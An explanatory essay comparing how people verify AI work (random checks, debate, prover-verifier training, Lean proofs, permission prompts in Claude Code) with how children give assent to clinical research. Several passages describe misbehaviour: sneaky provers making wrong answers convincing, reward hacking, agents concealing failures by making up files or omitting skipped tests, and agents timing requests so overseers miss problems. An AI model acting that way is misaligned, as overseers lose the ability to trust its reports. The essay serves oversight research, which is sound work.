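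Let c be the lowest chance that the person checking does a check correctly, and q the highest chance that a false claim passes a check she does correctly. In the worst case, a false claim passes whenever she makes a mistake, so its chance of passing one check is at most 1 − c(1 − q), and its chance of passing n checks is at most (1 − c(1 − q))ⁿ. In the worst case for a true claim, any mistake makes her reject it, so her chance of accepting it is at least cⁿ, provided the AI always gives her the details she needs.

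If q is one half, the results for the officer would be:

| Checks she does correctly | Number of checks | Wrong changes accepted, at most | Correct changes accepted, at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 5 | 3.3% | 95.1% |
| 99% | 10 | 0.1% | 90.4% |
| 95% | 5 | 4.0% | 77.4% |
| 95% | 10 | 0.2% | 59.9% |

Each extra check protects against wrong changes but gives a correct change another chance to be rejected. An officer who does 95 percent of checks correctly might reject as many as 40 percent of correct changes after ten checks. She could reject fewer of them by redoing any sum that doesn't match before she rejects the change, which would in effect raise c.

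For these limits to hold, each check must have its stated chance of exposing a mistake whatever has happened before, including anything the agent has said, but the checks don't have to be independent. Ten questions about the same employee would fail this requirement, because once the first answer is right, the other nine probably will be too. Ten sums by an officer who has misunderstood the overtime rules would also fail it.

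Zhang and colleagues use the example of a conference organiser who asks an AI for a timetable without clashes. She lists everything that has to be true, for instance that a speaker's two sessions don't overlap, and checks items drawn at random. If the list has 100 items and only one is false, each draw has a one in a hundred chance of picking it. If she does 90 percent of checks correctly, she would need more than 300 passed checks to keep the chance of accepting a bad timetable below 5 percent. Going through the whole list twice would take only 200 checks and miss the false item at most 1 percent of the time. Random checks work better when a mistake would show up in many places than when it would show up in only one.

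A well-chosen test can sometimes make a single mistake easier to find. Suppose a computer claims to have multiplied two large tables of numbers. A checker can pick columns of the answer at random and add them together. Using Freivalds' check, she can then calculate what the sum should be without redoing the whole multiplication, and compare the two. If one number in the answer is wrong, there is an even chance that she picked its column, so each check catches the mistake half the time, however large the tables are.

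Zhang and colleagues calculated that five such checks could be safer than having a person do the whole multiplication. The chance of accepting a wrong answer was at most 3.3 percent with the checks, compared with 6.2 percent for the full calculation. But these figures relied on assumptions about how mentally demanding each method was. Halving the assumed demand of the full calculation lowered its maximum to 3.4 percent, and it accepted more correct answers. Nobody has yet measured these quantities in people.

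They also ran simulations in which one AI model, the verifier, questioned another, the prover, without any of the carefully designed checks. When the prover was told to defend a wrong answer to a graduate-level science question, the verifier accepted it 6.1 percent of the time, or 9.1 percent when the prover was also told that the verifier was a smaller model. That difference could easily be due to chance. On a harder set of questions with an ordinary prover, the same verifier accepted 32.1 percent of wrong first answers and only 25 percent of right ones. An exchange of questions and answers can look like a thorough review even when the questioner can't tell right answers from wrong ones.

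### Two AIs and a judge

The officer may not know which questions to ask, so a second AI could look for the weak points. In 2018 Irving and colleagues proposed debate, in which two equally capable AIs argue for opposing answers and a weaker judge, a person or another AI, picks the winner. Each debater has a reason to expose the other's mistakes, and the judge only has to assess the point in dispute. Irving and colleagues hoped that refuting a lie would be easier than telling a convincing one.

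In the payroll case, one AI might argue that the new code pays everyone correctly. A second AI might point to a cleaner who changed her hours twice in March and would lose some of her overtime. The officer can work out that payslip by hand. Debate would help the officer less if the second AI could find only a problem in the code itself, or if neither AI noticed the mistake.

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested debate on scientific and technological subjects that most people know little about. Participants chose between two statements, read a short debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. Their accuracy rose from 41.3 to 57.6 percent. Other participants questioned a single AI that argued for one of the statements, whether or not it was correct, and their accuracy fell from 51.3 to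 48.8 percent.

The improvement after debate was statistically significant, but participants started below the 50 percent expected from guessing and finished only about eight points above it. They finished nine points above the group with a single adviser, but each group had fewer than a hundred people, so that difference could be due to chance. The evidence that debate beats a single adviser is therefore weaker than the evidence that debate helped.

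Combining several people's answers worked better. When Carro and colleagues weighted each person's vote by her confidence, the groups' accuracy rose from 45.8 percent before the debate to 65.3 percent after it. Letting people discuss the debate afterwards did not improve accuracy further.

When AI models were the judges, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9 to 90.4 percent but lowered that of Gemma, a small open model, from 72.3 to 47.5 percent. Panels of AI judges also tended to follow the majority. In panels of seven copies of the same model, judges in the minority gave up a right answer 16.5 percent of the time and a wrong one 8.6 percent of the time. In panels of different models, they gave up a right answer 11.1 percent of the time and a wrong one 27.8 percent of the time. A company that wants several AI reviewers should probably not use copies of the same model.

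*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) may explain part of the mixed record. Weaker models judged whether a stronger model had correctly solved a programming problem or logic puzzle. In some runs only the stronger model argued for its solution, and in others a critic also said whether it agreed. The critic helped in three of the five pairs of models, where judges accepted wrong solutions 7 to 10 percentage points less often.

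In those three pairs, the critic was better than the judge at spotting mistakes, and the judge checked what the critic said. In the other two, the critic was only about as good as the judge, and the judge did much less checking once the critic had spoken, treating its opinion as testimony. Five pairs are too few to establish a rule, but a company could test for both conditions before relying on a critic. A single critique might be enough, because judges did about as well with one as with further rounds of argument.

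Developers can also train a model on the judge's verdicts in debates. Carro and colleagues credit *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) with the first evidence that this reduces reward hacking compared with ordinary training on another AI's ratings. Reward hacking means earning a high score without doing what the score was meant to measure. Carro and colleagues also cite work in which debaters trained on mathematics became more accurate but also learned to exploit the judge's weaknesses.

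### Training a model to be easy to check

In debate, the judge gets help after the AI has given an answer. Developers can also train a model to give answers that are easier to check in the first place. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, did this with school mathematics problems whose answers they already knew. They used a large model as the prover and a much smaller one, typically trained with about a thousandth of the computing power, as the verifier. The training went in rounds:

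1. They trained the verifier to give correct solutions higher scores than incorrect ones.
2. They trained the prover in two roles. In the helpful role, it earned the most for correct solutions that the verifier scored highly. In the sneaky role, it earned the most for wrong solutions that the verifier scored highly.
3. They added the prover's new solutions to the examples for the next verifier, so that it could learn to catch the tricks that had fooled the last one.
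4. They returned the prover to its starting point and trained it again, now against the better verifier.

Over the rounds, the sneaky prover needed more training to find wrong solutions that fooled the verifier. Kirchner and colleagues also tested whether the helpful prover's solutions had become easier for people to check, giving contractors 45 seconds to judge each one. The contractors became faster and more accurate as the rounds went on. By the end, they judged the solutions about as well as those the model had written before this training, and far more of the new solutions were correct.

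For comparison, Kirchner and colleagues trained the same model only to get the right answer. It became very accurate, but it started solving each problem in several ways, and its later solutions were largely unintelligible. The contractors got slower and less accurate at judging them. The solutions from the model trained to be checkable stayed readable, but fewer were correct, a loss of accuracy called the legibility tax. Kim and Lee, who later tried to remove this tax, reported about 60 percent correct for the checkable model and 80 percent for the one trained only for correct answers.

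A third version was rewarded only for convincing the verifier, whether or not its answer was right. It eventually learned to get high scores with mostly wrong answers.

The contractors also became worse at spotting the sneaky prover's mistakes, which grew subtler with each round. Kirchner and colleagues warn that this result comes from a pilot study with design flaws. If it is right, the training that makes honest answers easier to check also produces a model better at hiding errors. The two provers were a single model following different instructions, so a developer would need to make sure that nobody could bring out the sneaky role later. But a sneaky model could help a company create planted mistakes for testing its officers and AI reviewers.

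A verifier trained with a ten-thousandth of the prover's computing power made the training unstable, and one as large as the prover didn't become harder to fool. Kirchner and colleagues thought that a very weak verifier might be unable to check anything, and that a sneaky prover could easily predict the mistakes of a verifier like itself. They couldn't rule out that different settings would have worked.

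The contractors were also a poor stand-in for the finance officer. They struggled because they had only 45 seconds, and could presumably have solved a school mathematics problem themselves with more time, whereas more time would not help her read the code. The method also needs many problems with known answers, which a company has for past payslips but not for most of its decisions.

### Separating the solver from the translator

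One model may not need to both solve a problem and explain the solution. Kirchner and colleagues suggested letting one model solve the problem in any way, then training a second to turn the result into something people can follow. Kim and Lee (2026) tried this in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*. They trained a solver only to be correct and then left it unchanged. A translator rewrote its solutions for a small verifier, while a sneaky translator tried to make wrong answers convincing.

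The solver got 57.0 percent of test problems right, and the translated solutions got 56.9 percent, so translation barely reduced accuracy. A single model trained to be both correct and checkable got 22.3 percent. This comparison probably overstates the new method's advantage, because the single model couldn't reason privately before writing its solution, and Kim and Lee acknowledge that this may have lowered its accuracy. They also used small, old models and didn't test whether people found the translations easier to check.

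The method's main risk is an unfaithful translation. Kim and Lee report that the translator was faithful 99.8 percent of the time, but they count a translation as faithful if its final answer matches the solver's, even if the reasoning is completely different. This might not matter for a mathematics problem, since a sound argument for the right answer is still sound if the solver found the answer another way.

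If the payroll change also shortened how long the system keeps its logs, a translator could leave that out and still give the officer the right overtime figures, with clear working. The omission would matter, but the translation would be perfectly faithful by Kim and Lee's measure. To catch it, the company would have to check the translation against a list of everything the code changes, produced by a separate program.

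The solver was wrong on 43 percent of the problems, and on those a faithful translator also had to present the wrong answer. In Kim and Lee's theory, a perfect verifier would reject it. With a real verifier, a good translator might make the wrong answer more convincing than the solver's muddled account, which could have made a reader suspicious.

### Believing a proof before understanding it

Mathematicians have recently had to decide whether to believe long AI proofs that they haven't had time to understand. Around 2008 the computer scientists Scott Aaronson and Andris Ambainis made a conjecture about polynomials, which are formulas built by adding and multiplying variables. If it was true, quantum computers could not answer yes-or-no questions about random data by reading exponentially less of it than ordinary computers must.

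In November 2026, the startup Physical Superintelligence (PSI) announced a proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture. PSI reports that its research system, running an unreleased Anthropic model, had a complete proof on the third day of its run (*A proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture*, 2026). Lean, a proof assistant that checks every step of a proof written in a precise formal language, then accepted the proof. Four researchers who had recently settled a special case read it afterwards and wrote a shorter account for other experts.

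Aaronson (2026), in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)*, wrote that he hadn't yet understood the proof but believed it was correct because it had a Lean certificate and human experts had already gone through it and understood it. As the verifier, he relied on a program and on colleagues to do the checking.

An earlier attempt shows why this may be more reliable than his own understanding. In 2019 the mathematicians Nathan Keller and Ohad Klein announced a proof of the same conjecture in a clear 19-page paper. In *The Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture (2008-2019)*, Aaronson described working through it from start to finish, taking some standard facts on trust. He thought he understood it reasonably well and called it great. Then another mathematician found what looked like a fatal flaw in one step, and Keller and Klein withdrew the paper. Aaronson had missed the flaw even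 though he had helped to pose the problem, knew the subject well and had followed the argument.

Lean would reject a proof with a gap like that, whoever wrote it and however persuasive it was. Its soundness is close to ideal and doesn't depend on how much more capable the prover is than the proof's readers. Readers still need to check that the formal statement Lean verified is the conjecture, but a statement is usually much shorter than its proof, so this is far less work than checking the proof themselves.

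Even after a machine has checked that a result is true, people need an explanation of what follows from it, which the certificate doesn't provide. One computer scientist told his 137,000 followers that the dream of quantum supremacy was dead. Aaronson replied that the proof ruled out only one kind of advantage, which he and Ambainis had already predicted didn't exist, and that it had no effect on the best-known uses of quantum computers. He put a short plain-language summary at the top of his post.

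### Why most decisions have no such checker

Lean can check a proof because mathematicians can state exactly what they want to prove. The company could try the same with payroll, by writing its overtime rules in a formal language and asking the agent to prove that the code follows them. This would be worth doing if the rules are clear enough, but someone would first have to decide how to handle cases they don't cover, such as an employee who goes part-time halfway through a night shift. A proof about overtime also would not verify anything about the logs unless somebody had thought to include them.

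Zhang and colleagues say that their guarantees don't extend to preferences, creative work or contested judgements, because these have no agreed truth to check against. The guarantees also don't cover claims about what a program does with every possible input, which is what the officer would most like to know. She could ask a narrower question, such as what the new code would have paid everyone last month. An ordinary program could run the old and new versions and list every payslip that differs. If anyone on the list hadn't changed their hours, something would be wrong, and she could check the rest by hand. This wouldn't show her how the code handles situations that didn't arise last month.

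For other decisions the evidence doesn't exist yet. No checker can tell the ten-year-old girl's parents whether the new asthma drug will help her, because the researchers are running the trial to find out. The ethics committee can check that the dose follows from the earlier safety data and that the sums are right. But it has to judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable, and two careful committees could disagree about that without either making a mistake.

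### What a child can verify

Verification seems to have only a partial counterpart in assent. The researchers mainly want to know whether the girl is willing to take part. That is a preference, so she can't prove it and they can't compare it with a correct answer. They can look for signs that she has misunderstood or is trying to please someone, but asking her ten times wouldn't make them 1,024 times surer and might just wear her down.

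During assent, adults use teach-back or a quiz to check whether the child has understood, whereas in an interactive proof the weaker party tests the stronger one. The trials of assent materials likewise measured whether children understood what adults told them, not whether they could have noticed if it was false. The adults who check the researchers' claims are mostly on the ethics committee.

The girl can check some of what she is told, though usually only after she has agreed to take part. If the nurse says the cream will numb her arm, she will find out at the first blood test. If the researchers promise to stop when she asks, she can test that by asking. These checks protect her only if she can still leave the study, and she learns nothing from them about the dose. They may help her decide whether to believe the same people about the next visit, although someone can be honest about needles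 and still be wrong about a drug.

This suggests that the company should let the finance officer test the agent, as well as testing her. She should wait until the agent has submitted its final code and then choose which payslips to examine, so that it can't prepare for her questions. The company could also make the first changes small and reversible, so that she can compare the agent's predictions with the results. But a good record on small changes is weak evidence about a large one, especially if the agent can tell which changes she will check.

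## Observation of assent in clinics and of approval in AI use

Most trials of assent materials used imaginary studies, and people who judged AI answers in experiments usually had little to lose from a mistake. In a hospital or an office, more is at stake and there is less time. Parents may have learned the day before that their daughter has leukaemia, and a programmer may have forty more requests to approve that morning. Researchers have studied these settings by interviewing families and recording consultations, and AI developers have counted how often their users click "approve".

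### What children in cancer research remembered

Unguru and colleagues (2010) interviewed 37 children and teenagers who had joined cancer studies for *The Experiences of Children Enrolled in Pediatric Oncology Research*. According to Relias Media's *Explain research, give kids greater role*, 19 of them (51 percent) didn't know or remember that their treatment was research. Twenty-seven said they had joined to help other children, so most had some idea of what research is for. But 27 also wrongly believed that the research treatment was no riskier than any other and that their medicines were already proven best for their illness.

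Some of the children had enrolled months earlier and may have forgotten what they once knew. But forgetting probably isn't the whole explanation. HealthDay (2010) reported that 19 of 22 children in a clinical trial said they hadn't understood the doctors' explanation when they agreed to take part.

All 37 children wanted a part in the decision, but nearly half said they had had little or none, and 14 said they hadn't felt free to refuse. A fair number told Unguru they had enrolled mainly because a parent or doctor said to. All but one wanted to decide together with their parents. Thirty-two would have liked someone to explain research better beforehand, and about half of those wanted this even if it delayed their treatment, though that is easier to say once treatment has begun than on the day of a diagnosis.

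Children do much better in easier circumstances. Cotrim, Granja and colleagues (2021), in *Children's Understanding of Informed Assents in Research Studies*, questioned 52 Portuguese patients aged 10 to 17 who were about to have an ultrasound scan of the heart during exercise. They were basically healthy, the test was simple and a doctor had just explained it. Most scored close to the maximum. But the questionnaire gave two points for agreeing with a statement, one for being unsure and none for disagreeing, so a child could have got full marks by agreeing with everything to please the doctor, who also collected the answers. The children scored lower, an average of 1.4 out of 2, on whether the scan might fail to settle what was wrong with them.

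### Recordings of leukaemia consultations

A recording can establish whether a doctor left something out or the family missed it, which an interview can't. Kodish, Eder and colleagues (2004), in *Communication of Randomization in Childhood Leukemia Trials*, observed and taped 137 consultations at six American children's hospitals between 1999 and 2001. Each was with the family of a child who had just been diagnosed with acute leukaemia and could join a randomised trial. They interviewed the parents shortly afterwards.

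Doctors explained random assignment in 83 percent of the consultations, yet 68 of the 137 parents (50 percent) didn't understand it. Even if every parent who got no explanation was among those 68, about 45 of them heard one and still didn't understand. Families enrolled 84 percent of the children, so at least 46 children joined a trial although the parent interviewed hadn't understood that chance would decide the treatment, unless some parents worked it out before deciding.

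Parents from ethnic minorities and poorer families were less likely to understand, but the explanations parents received also differed. In a comparison by Simon and colleagues, described by the Institute of Medicine, 14 percent of parents who didn't speak English understood randomisation, compared with 60 percent of white English-speaking parents. Staff had explained the consent document to 48 percent of the first group and 92 percent of the second.

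The consultations were long and crowded. In an earlier account of the project, Kodish (2003), in *Improving Informed Consent in Childhood Cancer Trials*, gave an average of 78 minutes, with six or seven people present. Doctors said that the trial was voluntary in 94 percent of cases and mentioned the right to withdraw in 71 percent. A third of the parents showed no sign of being able to distinguish joining the trial from having treatment outside it. (This account says doctors explained randomisation in 74 percent of cases, not 83, perhaps because the team later counted explanations differently.)

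Parents who asked more questions understood more. Asking may have helped them understand, or those who already followed the discussion may have found it easier to think of questions.

Three-quarters of the consultations took place without the child. Many of the patients were very young, but older children were often absent too. Olechnowicz and colleagues (2002), as summarised by the Institute of Medicine, analysed 85 consultations. Of these, 34 concerned children over seven, and the child was present at only 14 of those. When children attended, their parents asked fewer questions and doctors were less likely to give the child's chances in numbers.

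This complicates the case for having children in the room. The parents may have held back to avoid frightening their child, and may have learned less about the trial as a result. The numbers are small, and nobody assigned children to attend or stay away, so the families who brought a child may have differed in other ways. Still, it would be sensible to give parents time alone with the doctor as well as a conversation that includes the child. A group of parents from Kodish's project proposed holding the consultation in stages, with staff confirming understanding of each part before starting the next.

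People in shock also find it harder to understand what they are told. The Institute of Medicine describes interviews with 24 mothers of children with cancer, many of whom found the boundary between research and treatment unclear or irrelevant. Nine mothers of children with diabetes could all tell the two apart, but their children were stable and the mothers had had time to get used to the illness. The payroll officer with wages due on Friday is under far less strain than a parent in a cancer ward, but if she can choose when to review a change, she should probably choose a quieter day.

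Many parents dealt with the difficulty by trusting the doctor. One told Kodish's team, "I have to trust her unconditionally." In an Australian study of 64 parents whose children had completed a trial, 15 percent thought strict consent procedures were unnecessary because they would follow the doctor's advice anyway, and only a third knew they could have withdrawn their child. Parents in Kodish's project also took offence at the idea of being tested on their understanding after the consultation. Teach-back may therefore need tact. A doctor can say she wants to check how well she has explained something, and a company can say the same to its finance officer.

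Recordings also have weaknesses. Everyone knew they were being taped, so the doctors may have explained more carefully than usual. If they did, ordinary consultations would be worse than the recorded ones. And a tape of a parent saying "yes, I see" doesn't show whether she understood.

### Saying yes for the family

*Children's participation in assent to paediatric oncology research*, published in September 2026, reports interviews in Sweden in which families described what happened before and after such consultations. The researchers spoke to 11 children with cancer, 17 siblings and nine parents. The children were 5 to 13 years old, and their interviews lasted 15 minutes on average.

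Arvid, an eight-year-old with cancer, said he had gone along with the research because his parents thought it was a good idea. Ella, a 12-year-old sibling, knew that her mother thought the study was important and would have been upset if she refused. "I kind of did it for her sake," she said, laughing. Another sibling, 13-year-old Alva, said her parents had already decided. Nine-year-old Samuel knew only that two people were coming to talk to him.

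None of these children complained. They generally said they were glad to have taken part, and some valued having someone outside the family to talk to. Yet some also thought they might have declined if they had felt entirely free. Both could be true of the same child, such as Ella, who may have agreed for her mother's sake, not necessarily a bad reason, and still enjoyed taking part.

Emil's case is more troubling. He was 11, had a sibling with cancer, and didn't like talking about what had happened. He told his parents that he really didn't want to take part. They accepted this, but the next day they asked whether he was sure, and he said he could try. Swedish law doesn't let researchers include a child under 15 who understands a study and objects. But Emil objected at home, and the researchers would have known only that he had agreed, unless his parents told them about the objection.

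Parents also kept information from their children to protect them, and the children sometimes hid their worries to protect their parents. Each side could then take the other's calm as a sign that all was well. Eight-year-old Oscar screamed when staff came in, and his mother was still convinced that nobody could have discussed research with him then. Parents said that their children became easier to talk to once they had settled. They had expected the researchers to come back and explain the study, but the researchers didn't.

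Of the 28 children interviewed, 26 had taken part in a family support programme. The researchers managed to recruit only two others to talk about joining clinical studies, so most of the interview evidence about clinical research comes from parents. The researchers didn't interview families who had turned research down, and those families might have described the pressure differently.

### Children who ran away

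*Challenges for consent and community engagement* (Okello, Jones and colleagues, 2013) describes a trial in 101 Kenyan primary schools between 2010 and 2012, during which researchers observed children refusing. In some schools, health workers pricked children's fingers to test for malaria and treated those who had it, even if they felt well. Others received a programme to improve the teaching of reading, some received both, and some received neither. The children were about ten on average. Their parents consented, and staff then explained the procedures to the children and asked for their verbal assent.

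Most children agreed, but a small minority cried, refused the finger prick or wouldn't go into the testing room. In a few schools, children ran out of their classrooms when the team arrived. Among older children, one refusal sometimes led others to refuse. Some parents brought back children who had run away and insisted that the staff test them while the parents watched. Some teachers also pressed children to take part.

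The field staff discouraged this, and they didn't test children who openly objected. But they worried that the trial could fail if children refused because of a rumour or a needless fear. So they tried to make the procedure less frightening, and teachers and health workers had their own fingers pricked in front of the class. Refusals became less common as the trial went on. Okello and colleagues suggest that the children had got used to the team. Some may also have concluded that running was pointless if their parents would bring them back. The researchers didn't count the refusals or interview the children about them, so it is hard to know how much each reason contributed.

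Some older children said their parents had told them not to take part, although those parents had never formally withdrawn consent. The parents may have found it easier to refuse through the child than to tell the researchers directly.

The teachers in the reading programme resemble the finance officer more than the children do. Education officials had decided that the programme was part of the teachers' normal work and didn't require their individual consent. No teacher refused the training, but back in their classrooms some didn't teach the programme as planned. Okello and colleagues call these "silent refusals" and suggest that they let teachers avoid the work without offending their superiors.

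Researchers can also handle a child's open refusal well. Varejão, Espírito Santo and Ribeiro (2022), in *The importance of applying the statement of assent to children and adolescents*, followed 17 patients aged 6 to 17 whom they had invited to join a trial in Rio de Janeiro of laser acupuncture for nausea during chemotherapy. A few days after signing, nine-year-old Ana said she wanted to stop, though her mother wanted her to continue. The researcher told the mother that Ana's wish had to be respected, asked Ana whether she was sure, and let her leave. Ana became calmer and thanked the researcher.

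Junior, who was 16, said he didn't want to be a "guinea pig". The researcher explained that other studies had already used the laser on children, and Junior signed. The explanation was a reasonable answer to his worry about safety, but he was still going to be part of an experiment. This account comes from the researchers, who had an interest in presenting their own recruitment well.

### How little most studies record

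Researchers often don't report how they asked for assent, so it is hard to tell how typical any of this is. *Operationalization of assent for research participation in pre-adolescent children* (Cayouette, O'Hearn and colleagues, 2022) reviewed 79 studies that had enrolled children. Only 28 gave a minimum age for seeking assent, and it ranged from 5 to 13. The ten-year-old with asthma would have been old enough to be asked in only some of those 28.

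Thirty-three of the 79 didn't report how the researchers obtained assent, and only 13 described what they told the children. Four used a child's cognitive ability to decide whether to ask for the child's assent. Fourteen gave the share of children who agreed, or enough information to calculate it. That share ranged from 32 to 100 percent, with a median of 89 percent.

Researchers who didn't report how they asked may still have asked carefully. But Cayouette and colleagues included only papers that had "assent" in the title or abstract and described the process in some way, so other studies probably report even less. The problem also seems to go beyond reporting. Norberg Wieslander and colleagues cite research in which, according to parents, up to a third of school-aged children had no part in the decision to join a randomised trial.

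### Clicking "approve"

People who use AI agents leave much better records, because software can log every decision. Until August 2026, Claude Code, Anthropic's agent for programmers, normally asked users for permission before it ran a command or changed a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the result as "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. Users could avoid the requests by confining the agent to an isolated part of the computer or by switching off all permission prompts, though Anthropic considers the second option unsafe in most situations.

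Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that users approved 97 percent of requests. Users could have reached that rate while reviewing carefully, because most requests were probably for safe, routine commands, as Anthropic acknowledges. If 2 percent of commands were dangerous, a perfect reviewer would approve 98 percent. The log records the click but not whether the person read the command. It also excludes users who switched the prompts off.

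The only way to find out whether people are paying attention is to include commands they ought to reject. Anthropic did this, according to the software vendor Hyrax, and people blocked 143 of 1,053 dangerous commands, or 13.6 percent. They blocked roughly 17 percent early in a session but only about 5 percent after 50 or more requests. A program that sorts commands into safe and dangerous blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89 percent.

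This is much stronger evidence of inattention than the 97 percent, though it comes from a test. The fall from 17 to 5 percent is consistent with fatigue, but unless the same people faced similar commands early and late, some of it could reflect differences between short and long sessions. Even the early figure is very low, so fatigue can't be the only problem. Some people may not have recognised the commands as dangerous even before they got tired.

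Anthropic has made automatic review the default on several of its plans. It reports that this did at least as well as manual review on every measure it tested. The classifier still let through 116 of the dangerous commands. Anthropic also reports that business customers who use automatic review complete about 25 percent more code changes, so the company benefits commercially from fewer interruptions. However, people who adopt the feature may have been heavier users to begin with.

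The classifier checks whether an action is safe, somewhat as an ethics committee does for a study, but it can't determine whether the user wants the action. For example, a command to delete last year's payroll reports may be technically safe because the company has copies, but the finance officer may still not want them deleted.

Users seem to behave differently when the agent shows them a plan for the whole task. Hyrax reports that they reject 39 percent of plans, and infers that they read plans carefully but approve individual requests by reflex. That may be right, though a user can also reject a plan because she has thought of a better way to do the job. A plan also describes what the user will get, which she may be able to judge even if the commands mean little to her. This is a reason to ask the finance officer once about the overtime rules and the employees affected, instead of forty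 times about separate steps.

A readable plan is also risky, because a person who reads only the plan won't notice if the agent departs from it halfway through. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) cites research in which experienced developers treated an agent's plan as a "faithful proxy" for what it would do, and assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests.

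Mitchell and colleagues argue that overseeing agents makes people worse at overseeing them. People do less of the work themselves, so they lose the skills and detailed knowledge they would need to step in, and then they rely on the agents more. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described a similar "irony of automation" in 1983. Careless approvals would also make human feedback less useful for training.

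The paper is an argument based on a review, with no new measurements. Some of its evidence comes from programmers' own accounts, and some is only loosely related, such as a study of brain activity in people writing essays with a chatbot. In the Google DeepMind experiments, people who checked sentences without AI help became more accurate with practice. Perhaps checking maintains a person's skills while watching an agent work weakens them, but nobody seems to have followed the same overseers long enough to find out.

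The paper's suggestions don't depend on its whole argument. Besides planting known errors, a company could have people do some of the work without the agent, and check whether they spend longer on complicated changes than on simple ones. It could also check whether an overseer asks for more information when more is at stake, since one who has stopped asking has probably stopped reviewing. Mitchell and colleagues warn that such monitoring can become workplace surveillance. An officer who knows her manager is timing her may also leave the window open while she does something else.

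### What agents leave out of their reports

Even an attentive overseer can make mistakes if the agent's report is incomplete. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which agents that ran into an obstacle concealed their failure by giving unsupported results, replacing a source they couldn't get with another, or making up files. The research shows that agents can hide failures, but not how often they do so in ordinary use.

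An omission can be hard to spot because everything in the report may be true. Suppose the payroll agent can't open the file on night-shift workers. It tests the new code on everyone else and reports that all the tests passed. The officer doesn't know the file exists, so she has no reason to ask about it.

Mitchell and colleagues also worry that an agent could learn which failures its overseer is likely to catch. It might then time a request, or word an explanation, so that she misses the others. For example, it could submit the change just before wages go out, when she has no time to ask what the tests covered.

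They suggest comparing an agent's summary with the raw log of its actions. A company can also give the agent an impossible task, such as summarising a deliberately deleted file, and see whether it reports that it couldn't do the task. In the payroll case, a separate program could list every file the agent failed to open and every test it skipped, and put the list above the agent's account.

Doctors also leave things out. In Kodish's project, they failed to mention the right to withdraw in 29 percent of the consultations. But the parents almost always saw a consent document as well, and an ethics committee has to review what researchers plan to tell families. The document could at least make up for a doctor's omission, even if many parents found it hard to follow. The officer, by contrast, may get no account other than the agent's summary.

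### Formalities, trust and silent refusals

A high rate of agreement means little by itself. Parents enrolled 84 percent of the children in the leukaemia project, and programmers approved 97 percent of Claude Code's requests. Either figure could come from people who considered the request and agreed, or from people who thought their answer was a formality. A company can plant errors to find out which it is, but nobody could ethically test a sick child by inviting her to join a harmful study. It may also be reasonable for most families to say yes, since an ethics committee should already have rejected the bad studies.

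Trusting someone else's judgement can also be reasonable, depending on whose it is. Arvid relied on his parents, who loved him and weren't recruiting for a study. A developer who takes an agent's plan as an accurate account of what it will do is relying on the agent that is asking for approval. Even a child's trust in her parents protects her less if they are relying on the doctor and haven't understood the trial themselves, and half the parents in the leukaemia recordings hadn't. For the same reason, a company with two reviewers should ask each what they personally checked.

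Refusals are the hardest to see. Emil's no had become a yes before he met a researcher, and the Kenyan teachers attended the training and then quietly taught as before. A finance officer who doesn't trust the agent, but whose manager has already announced that it works, might similarly approve every change and recalculate the wages in her own spreadsheet. In the company's log, she would look like a satisfied user. The company would learn of her distrust only if somebody she doesn't report to asked her and she believed she was allowed to say no.
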